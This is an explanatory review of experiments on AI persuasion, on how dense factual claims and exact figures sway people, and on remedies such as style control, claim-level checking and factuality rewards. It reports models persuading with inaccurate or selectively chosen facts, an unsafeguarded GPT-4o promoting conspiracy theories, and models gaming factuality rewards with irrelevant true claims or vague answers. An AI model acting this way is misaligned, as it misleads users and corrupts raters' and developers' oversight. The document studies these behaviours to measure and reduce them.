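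GPT-4o then listed the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the averages for the eight prompts and found that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). They randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model's arguments more relevant or better organized, and any persuasion gained that way would inflate the 0.30 estimate.

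They also estimated that claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions (combinations of model, prompt and training), and 75% among models post-trained by their developers. These percentages cover only differences between conditions. Two people who talked to the same model under the same prompt could still respond very differently for reasons unrelated to claim density.

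Raters of AI answers usually read a single answer and don't argue with it. In the same experiments, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. The conversations were 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, so the message had roughly two thirds of the conversations' effect. However, the link between factual claims and persuasion was found in the conversations, and it may be weaker or stronger in a short text.

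### Picking the most persuasive reply

AI replies can come to contain more facts without anyone asking for them. Hackenburg and colleagues also built a reward model, but theirs predicted how much a reply would change the listener's mind, not whether a rater would prefer it. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to make these predictions. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies (20 in a later study), and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

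This procedure does not change the persuading model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The reward model only selects from responses the persuading model would have written anyway. Like RLHF, though, the procedure favours whatever scores well.

For two Llama models with ordinary chat training, picking the best reply raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points. It also added 1.15 claims per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

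Selecting replies for persuasion raised claim density, but the extra claims probably account for little of the gain in persuasion. At 0.30 points each, 1.15 extra claims would add about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. This estimate is rough because the 0.30 comes from comparing prompts, but it suggests that the reward model mostly picked replies for other qualities, such as how well an argument suited the listener.

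Commercial models gained less from the procedure. It made no difference to their persuasiveness in one study and added 0.80 points in another. In the second study, it also added 0.32 claims, an increase that could be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from.

They also fine-tuned the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points but had no reliable effect on persuasion. Training on persuasive conversations therefore doesn't have to make a model less accurate.

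### More claims, and a larger share of errors

To check accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate every claim from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. By that standard, 81% of the claims were accurate. The ratings agreed fairly well with those of the professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84).

The information prompt made the models' claims less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under the other prompts and 62% under the information prompt. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

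The number of accurate claims rose under the information prompt even though their share fell. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under that prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. Rounding those counts to 25 and 10 gives about 16 accurate and 9 inaccurate claims per conversation with the information prompt, compared with 8 and 2 without it. Accurate claims would double and inaccurate ones would more than quadruple, so the same person could learn more facts and also pick up more false beliefs.

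Greater persuasiveness also came with lower accuracy in other comparisons. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. In the 500 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive, the models made an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conversations.

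Errors could cause the extra persuasion or be a by-product of it. A model asked for 25 claims may run out of things it knows. To find out which, Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. It became 0.73 points less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance.

The instruction barely changed what the model did, so this result is only weak evidence that lying doesn't help. The share of inaccurate claims rose by just 2.51 percentage points, or about half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims. A difference that small could hardly have affected anyone's opinion, however persuasive false claims are.

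Across all the conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were not reliably more persuasive when the total number of claims was the same. An inaccurate claim therefore seems to persuade no better than an accurate one. But listeners would have some protection only if inaccurate claims were less persuasive than accurate ones, and the analysis doesn't establish that.

### An AI that writes at human speed

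*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, in conversations about ten UK policies. Participants were not told whether their partner was a person or a machine, so the machine heuristic can't easily explain the results. The AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters, even though the debaters chose the policies, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

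Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, reread their own conversations alongside how far each had shifted the listener's opinion, and could see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness did not reliably improve. The AI led them by 4.1 points.

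The researchers then limited the AI to about the debaters' speed and length. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words, whereas the AI normally replied in under a second with 294. The constrained AI wrote 55 words on average after a delay of about 92 seconds. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

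This is the most striking evidence for claim density, but the constraint made the AI's replies shorter and slower as well as reducing the number of claims. Short replies leave less room to explain, and slow ones give people time to think of objections. Two other findings suggest that claims matter. When Hackenburg and colleagues put claims and words in the same statistical model, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion. The constraint also lowered ratings of the AI's information most. Ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by 6 or 7.

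Coaching the debaters added about 1.6 claims per conversation. If that was a 54% increase, the coached debaters made between four and five claims per conversation. The constrained AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or the debaters had some other strength that the AI lacked.

Confident wording does not explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer boosters (words that stress certainty) and fewer hedges than the humans did, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce its advantage. It seems to have made plain statements, much like those in the impersonal numeric style. The experiments on "it is three o'clock" found that people often assume a speaker who states something plainly has checked it.

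In a further experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had the AI raise money for the charity Save the Children, in competition with professional canvassers. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, and it raised donations by 21 pence over a control conversation, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. But every AI conversation used those instructions, so the experiment can't show that the facts caused the increase. In earlier work that they cite, conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to act than at changing their opinions.

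### Three explanations for the effect of numbers

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive, and their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular listener finds convincing. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the arguments themselves.

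Only the last of these clearly describes unearned trust. Like exact figures, a large number of claims means less when it comes from a language model, which can list twenty facts with almost no effort. If people use the number of claims as a cue, even irrelevant claims should make a model more persuasive. If they add up the evidence, irrelevant claims should have no effect. If they are waiting for the right argument, a model could drop most of its claims and be just as persuasive, as long as it kept that argument.

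An experiment on conspiracy theories somewhat supports the idea that the right argument matters. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) recruited Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4 argue against it. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the model to keep its replies as short as possible, it made fewer claims per conversation (17.7 rather than 26.2), and belief fell by 13.8 points.

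If each claim added 0.30 points, removing 8.5 claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. After adjusting for initial belief, the shorter version was 2.7 points more effective, with a 95% interval from 1.5 points less effective to 6.9 points more effective. The interval narrowly excludes a 2.6-point reduction.

The 0.30 figure comes from British political opinions and may not apply to American conspiracy beliefs. Each added claim may also have less effect than the last. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 analysis used a logarithmic scale, on which going from 10 claims to 20 matters as much as going from 20 to 40. On that scale, if claims were the whole reason the constrained AI lost 4.2 points, cutting a third of them would mean a loss of about 1.5 points, which the conspiracy experiment can't rule out.

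Removing nearly all the facts did make a large difference. When Costello and colleagues told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it used stories and appeals to empathy, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. Specific factual claims fell from about 13 per conversation to fewer than one, but the instruction also removed cited sources and logical argument, so the result reflects the combined effect of losing all three. Costello and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues, in which AI canvassers in Canadian and Polish elections became far less persuasive without factual claims.

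Facts therefore seem to matter a great deal, but going from many facts to very many may make little difference. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues suggest that having the right counterevidence may matter more than having a lot of it, but they didn't test which of the model's claims people found convincing.

### True and false arguments

If listeners could judge the claims they hear, a model should be more persuasive when it argues for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this by randomly assigning a model to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

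One study used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, another used the standard version and allowed it to lie, and a third told the standard version to make only accurate arguments. The table shows how many points belief moved in the intended direction and how many of the model's claims were false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | False claims | Arguing against it | False claims |
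|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 13.6 points | 26.5% | 12.1 points | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 22.8% | 12.9 points | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 5.9% | 11.0 points | 4.0% |

In the first two studies, the model moved people about as far towards the theory as away from it, even though the arguments for it contained more falsehoods. In the study without safeguards, people who heard the case for the theory rated the arguments as stronger (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8) and more informative than people who heard the case against it, and their trust in AI rose more. The case against the theory did better in one respect, as 16% of those who heard it moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for the theory.

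The accuracy instruction cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by almost two thirds and left the effect of arguing against it about the same. The number of relevant, checkable claims hardly changed, from 12.6 per conversation to 12.0. The number of claims alone therefore can't explain why a model that could lie was much better at promoting conspiracies than one that had to be accurate.

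The change is too large to ignore, but there are reasons for caution. Costello and colleagues recruited people separately for each study. The averages of 12.6 and 12.0 also combine both sides of the argument, so claims for the theory may have fallen by more than the averages show. A model that has to be accurate may also argue for a false theory less firmly, or admit the theory's weaknesses.

On questions such as taxation or housing, a model can usually find facts to support either side, so it gains little by inventing them. This helps explain why fabrication made no difference in the British experiments. But nearly all the facts about the moon landing support one side, so a model arguing that it was faked has to make things up. False claims are therefore likely to matter most when a model is arguing for a false conclusion.

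None of these experiments presented the same argument with true facts to one group and false facts to another. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) comes fairly close, with assistants that argue for true or false answers to questions about science, logic and probability. But the arguments for a true answer will differ from those for a false one in more than accuracy.

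### Whether the persuasion is unearned

These experiments can't measure unearned trust directly, because raising the density of claims always adds new content. They can test whether people's responses depend on whether the claims are true, but the evidence on this conflicts.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) conclude that the number of claims an AI makes seems to drive persuasion whether or not the claims are accurate. They base this on 13 experimental conditions, across which the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. But 13 conditions are few, and the two counts overlap heavily because the total includes the accurate claims. One persuasive but inaccurate model could account for much of the difference.

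The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to listeners' ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly linked as accurate ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. Similarly, an evaluator in Wen and colleagues' experiment approved an answer because of its made-up statistics.

However, most of the claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate, and learning relevant facts, such as that a policy has worked elsewhere, is a good reason to change one's mind. The AI's lead over humans was larger among people who knew less about an issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more). This difference would be expected if the less knowledgeable people were learning something, but equally if they were easier to fool.

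Accurate facts can still mislead if they are selected to favour one side. Suppose 40 true facts bear on a housing policy, 20 in favour and 20 against. A model instructed to persuade might present only the 20 in favour, and a listener who took them as a fair sample would become much too confident. Another model could use the other 20 to move the same listener the opposite way. Both models would get a perfect score on a fact-check. A listener who knows that the model is trying to persuade can allow for this, but a person who asks a chatbot an ordinary question has less reason to suspect that the facts were selected.

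The conspiracy experiments suggest that people respond to the content of the claims. After a model had argued for a theory, participants had a second AI conversation, in which they learned that the model had misled them and read rebuttals of its false claims. In the study without safeguards, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. Correcting particular facts might not have undone the effect so thoroughly if the sheer bulk of the argument had impressed people. But the correction was also full of factual claims, so it may have worked in the same way as the original deception.

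These results also provide little evidence about the effect of numbers. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues list as specific factual claims both that a rod held out the Apollo flag and that steel reached 1,000°C, but only the second contains a figure. About half of the claims in that study were general statements, background or logical points rather than specific facts. A prompt that asks for facts and evidence probably produces more figures, but nobody reported how many, so the experiments can't show whether "25% less gas" persuades better than "less gas".

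### The effect after several months

Most of the change in opinion does not last. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the 2026 experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The difference in donations had also disappeared when participants received another £1 after about four and a half months.

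The AI kept about 14% of its persuasive effect and the humans kept about 5%, which is only weak evidence that people had thought the AI's claims over. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner, so the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans' if it had persuaded people by giving them more claims than they had time to weigh. The evidence is weak because the estimates behind those shares are imprecise. The AI's remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, and the humans' from −1.1 to 1.9.

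The decay of persuasive effects limits the harm that one conversation can do to a voter's opinions. It doesn't protect training in the same way, because people rate answers within minutes of reading them. A reward model learns from those ratings even if the raters no longer believe the answers a month later.

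## Ways to measure and reduce the effect

The effect of exact figures on trust still hasn't been tested directly. Researchers could show raters true and false AI answers, each with and without exact figures, and count how many they accept. The test would be fairly cheap, and its results would help developers decide which remedies are worth paying for.

### The missing experiment

The experiment needs a few hundred factual questions with known answers. Each answer has four wordings, so that figures and voice vary separately:

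| | Exact figure | Loose quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | A lid cuts gas use by 26%. | A lid cuts gas use by a quarter. |
| Personal | I can tell you that a lid cuts gas use by 26%. | I can tell you that a lid cuts gas use by a quarter. |

All four wordings are close enough to count as true if lids save 26%, and false if lids save 10%. None contains a hedge, so they are roughly equally assertive. Small changes in wording can still have side effects. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) reports that asking a model to be concise also makes it seem less expert. A separate group should therefore rate the wordings for confidence and formality, to check whether these differ too.

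Lay people and experts in each subject would then accept or reject the answers. Each rater could search the web, would earn a bonus for each correct verdict, and would see only one wording of each answer. Software would record how long they spent checking. If exact figures make people feel that somebody has already taken the measurement, raters should check less and accept more false answers. If a figure such as "26%" prompts them to look it up, they should check for longer and accept fewer. Experts seem more likely to react in the second way, because they may already know roughly what the number should be.

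Suppose that raters accept 50% of false answers with loose quantities and 55% of those with exact figures. The number of judgements needed in each group to detect that difference is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560, so 1,600 per group leaves a small margin. With two groups for false answers and two for true ones, the study would need 6,400 judgements from lay people and another 6,400 from experts. Measuring the effect of voice needs no extra judgements, because half of the answers in every group are written in a personal voice.

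A study would need about 3,100 judgements in each of four groups to show that figures raise acceptance of false answers by five percentage points more than they raise acceptance of true ones. This is more than a two-group comparison would need, because the estimate combines four uncertain percentages instead of two.

The formula assumes that judgements are independent, but one rater's judgements tend to be correlated because some raters are more lenient than others. If each rater gave 20 judgements of a single style, and any two of these had a correlation of 0.05, then 1,600 judgements would be worth only about 820 independent ones. Showing every rater equal numbers of each style largely solves this, since a rater's leniency then affects all the styles alike. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise, without data, that shared working conditions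 such as stress could also cause correlated errors across raters. Mixing the styles within each work session would guard against this.

Collecting the lay judgements for this experiment is quite feasible, though expert judgements would cost more. Raters in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), checked about 25 sentences an hour. At that speed, 6,400 judgements would take about 250 hours, less than a third of the time the study paid for in its first round.

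### Statistical control for style

Public leaderboards already try to separate style from quality. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), users vote between anonymous answers, and the votes determine each model's score. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that models can climb such rankings by using lists, links, bold text and emojis, which people tend to like. LMSYS (2024), which ran the site at the time, responded with "style control".

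The method adds a term to the formula that reward models use. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimate the probability that model A's answer beats model B's as:

1/(1 + e^−(a − b + γz))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in style between their answers, and γ is how much that difference sways voters. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the two answers' combined tokens, so 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. A computer finds the strengths and the value of γ that best fit the votes, and the leaderboard ranks models by strength alone.

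Style control originally adjusted for length, headers, bold text and lists, and length had by far the largest effect. With these adjustments, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

The features did not include numbers or technical words. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which covers July 2025 to October 2026, records new corrections for an answer's position on the screen and for models from the same company as those that wrote earlier replies in the conversation, but none for numbers or technical words. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

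Arena's results on emotional tone don't suggest that a dry style wins votes. For its *sentiment control*, Arena used a language model to sort answers into five tones. Neutral answers, defined as calm, factual and low in emotion, lost to answers in every other tone except mildly negative. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

That 64% isn't adjusted for length, layout or which models wrote the answers. The regression in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adjusts for all three, and its coefficients are 0.24 for length, 0.03 for a very positive tone and −0.03 for a neutral one. Tone therefore seems to matter much less than length. The votes also cover jokes and creative writing, where users may want warmth they wouldn't look for in a factual answer.

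Arena could easily add the number of figures to z, but the formula wouldn't account for whether the figures were right. If a model gives exact figures mainly when it has looked something up, voters who choose those answers for their accuracy would raise the γ for figures, and the adjustment would then deny the model credit for being accurate. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with length, since longer answers may also be better. Style also affected votes differently on Arena's search leaderboard, so in August 2025 Arena stopped applying style control there by default.

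Style control also corrects only the ranking, not the votes, so a developer who trains a model on those votes passes on their bias. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that a model can become significantly biased even when less than 1% of its training data is biased. Developers can correct the reward model itself, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for jargon using counterexamples. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* mentions reward models that score length separately from quality.

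### Rating one claim at a time

When raters give an answer a single score, a confident style can make up for an error. They could instead judge each claim separately. The dry answer about the lid contains three claims: that a lid saves 25% of the gas, that a litre boils 120 seconds sooner, and that the cause is lower evaporative heat loss. An answer's precision is the share of its claims that the evidence supports. If only the time is wrong, the precision is two thirds, however authoritative the answer sounds.

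Splitting an answer into claims removes much of its tone but leaves its figures in place. The claim about gas, for example, must still include "25%", so a rater who finds exact figures convincing may be just as convinced by the claim on its own.

People also often disagree about single claims. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students gave the same verdict on 73% of 200 claims. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two of their team label 300 claims, and the two agreed on 78%. Both thought 24 of the 300 weren't claims at all.

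The 300 claims came from VeriScore, a program that uses language models to extract claims from an answer and check them against web search results. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. It treats a claim without supporting evidence as if it were false, so a correct but obscure figure may lower an answer's score. The score also depends on where the evidence comes from. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points.

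Machines now do much of this work because having people do it costs an estimated $4 per long answer. Machines may also do it better. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), AI judges with fact-checking tools agreed with the correct verdicts on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. But much depends on the judges' instructions. Without tools, GPT-4o's agreement rose from 63% to 78% when the researchers changed only its prompt and how they extracted its verdict.

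### Training on checked facts

Checking claims against sources helps a grader recognize right answers, which seemed to matter in the corrected version of Wen and colleagues' experiment. Precision alone is a poor reward, though, because a model can reach 100% by making one safe claim. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used this reward instead:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μR

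T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that VeriScore finds support for. R is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 if it doesn't. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. Adding 1 to T prevents division by zero and penalizes very short answers. An answer whose only claim is correct scores 1/2 on the first term, while an answer with three claims, all correct, scores 3/4.

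A model can still raise the first term by adding true but useless claims. If one of the three claims about the lid is wrong, the term is 2/4, or 0.50. If the model then adds five claims such as that pans come in different sizes, the term rises to 7/9, or 0.78, which is higher than the 0.75 for three correct claims and nothing else.

The Meta researchers trained a small Llama model with several versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six tests, and its last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

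| What the reward included | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

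The reward for precision and detail produced the highest precision, but GPT-4o rated those answers lowest. The model had added general statements that were true but less relevant. In an early trial, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding relevance reduced this padding but reintroduced an AI judge, whose ratings may themselves favor specific detail.

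A high weight on detail increased the total from about 46 claims per answer to 61. If answers with more claims are more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest, this training would make the model more convincing as well as more accurate. Readers might then also believe the 17 unsupported claims more readily.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) removes the incentive to add useless true claims by giving no partial credit. The reward is 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the answer and the documents it retrieves, and 0 otherwise, so every added claim risks the whole reward. After this training, Qwen3-8B made 13.6 claims per biography instead of 30.0. Correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, while incorrect claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0. This is the best evidence here that training can remove invented detail with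 little loss of true detail.

In the same experiment, when an AI judge's score for overall quality was the only reward, the share of incorrect claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. The all-or-nothing reward cut it to 37.5%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by just 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

A model can also exploit the all-or-nothing reward by giving answers that say too little to contradict anything. Answers became short and uninformative when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was too weak. To discourage such answers, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also rewards a model for covering the relevant facts on a checklist.

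Results like these may not hold up well elsewhere. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods of training for factuality, including the one from Meta but not the all-or-nothing reward, and none reproduced in full. They also applied all five to the same small Llama model, where only two improvements over the untrained model were significant. One was a small gain from the Meta method, which appeared after they filtered out irrelevant claims. The other was the highest precision on biographies, but this was misleading because the answers averaged only 0.6 claims. However, they gave the Meta method only about a tenth of its original training, so the full version may still work.

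They also found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long answers, and argue that the Meta reward encourages such filler. The reward formula does encourage it, but their results don't clearly show that training with the reward added any. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered the untrained model's precision by 7 points on biographies and 13 on general questions, compared with 4 and 15 for the model trained with the Meta reward.

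### Sources, time and criticism for raters

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested ways to help fact-checkers. Their raters judged sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant reported the least confidence, where its verdicts were right only about 60% of the time.

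Showing raters search results and quotations without the assistant's verdict raised their accuracy from 69% to 73%. When the hidden verdict was right, these raters were correct 79.3% of the time, against 71.3% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they did no worse than raters without help (64.0% and 61.5%). Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the assistant was right but made raters reliably less accurate than unaided ones where it was wrong, so people can trust an explanation too much, just as they can an answer.

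Citations can raise trust in an answer even when the source is invented, and readers seldom open them. The raters in this experiment were shown quotations, so they could read the relevant words without opening a source. Quotations should be particularly useful for exact figures, since a reader can quickly see whether 25% also appears in the quotation. The experiment didn't vary the style of the sentences, so it can't confirm this.

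Another group saw the assistant argue for both verdicts, which neither helped nor harmed them. Two-sided arguments had seemed to help in a smaller experiment by Palod and colleagues, but the tasks differed, and either result could be partly due to chance.

Judgements were most accurate when people and the assistant divided the work. The researchers used the assistant's verdict when it was confident and a majority vote of raters who had quotations when it wasn't. This method was right for 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone and 89.3% when the raters had no quotations.

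In a later round, quotations no longer made a reliable difference to accuracy, and seeing the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made raters less accurate than having no help. Raters without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first round. The researchers attribute this improvement to practice. But raters in the later round averaged 13 judgements an hour, about half as many as in the first, so they may also have done better because they took longer.

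Giving people more time is not enough on its own. The freelancers in Wen and colleagues' reading task used the full three minutes per question and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. Criticism written by AI also has limits. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues point out that CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for faults in other models' output, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

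### A source or an error range for each figure

A developer could require a model to give a source or an error range with every exact figure. The model would have to link "25%" to a passage that reports the saving, or replace it with a range such as "15 to 35%". This would make figures harder to invent, so exactness would regain some of its value as a sign of knowledge. No study discussed here has tested such a rule on readers of AI answers, but related findings suggest how it could fail.

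If human raters enforce the rule, they may reward any figure with a citation next to it. A program has to open the source and check that the number appears there and refers to the same thing as in the answer, because an unrelated passage, such as one about heating oil, might also contain "25%".

Error ranges have a different weakness. Raters who prefer narrow ranges to accurate ones, as Yaniv and Foster's participants often did, would teach a model to give ranges that are too narrow. Forecasters avoid this with the interval score, where lower is better. For a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time, it is:

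score = width + 20 × distance by which the range misses the truth

If a lid saves 20%, "24 to 26%" scores 2 + 20 × 4 = 82 (lower is better), while "10 to 30%" scores 20. If the lid saves 25%, the narrow range scores 2 and the wide one still scores 20. A narrow range is therefore the better choice only when there is good evidence for it. Calculating the score requires the true value, so developers can use it only on questions whose answers they know.

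### Losing true detail

Readers need many figures and technical terms, so these should not all be penalized, even though that would be simpler. "Take 400 mg" is more useful and safer than "take some", and the correct name of a disease lets a patient look it up. Figures also make errors easier to find. "A lid saves gas" is true whether the saving is 2% or 25%, so a model that makes only such vague statements will do well on a claim-by-claim check while giving readers very little information.

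Chen, Asai and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore as a continuous reward. The share of incorrect claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but the model tended to write broad, obviously true statements instead of informative details. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares answers, dropped from 54.7 to 42.2. The model trained with the all-or-nothing reward scored 53.9.

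Penalizing all exact figures would not make the remaining ones more trustworthy, because it would remove figures from accurate and inaccurate answers alike. Suppose that checking figures against sources instead leaves exact figures in 60% of a model's accurate answers and invented ones in only 20% of its inaccurate answers. If half of the model's answers are accurate, an answer with an exact figure has a 75% chance of being accurate, and readers are right to trust it more than an answer without one.
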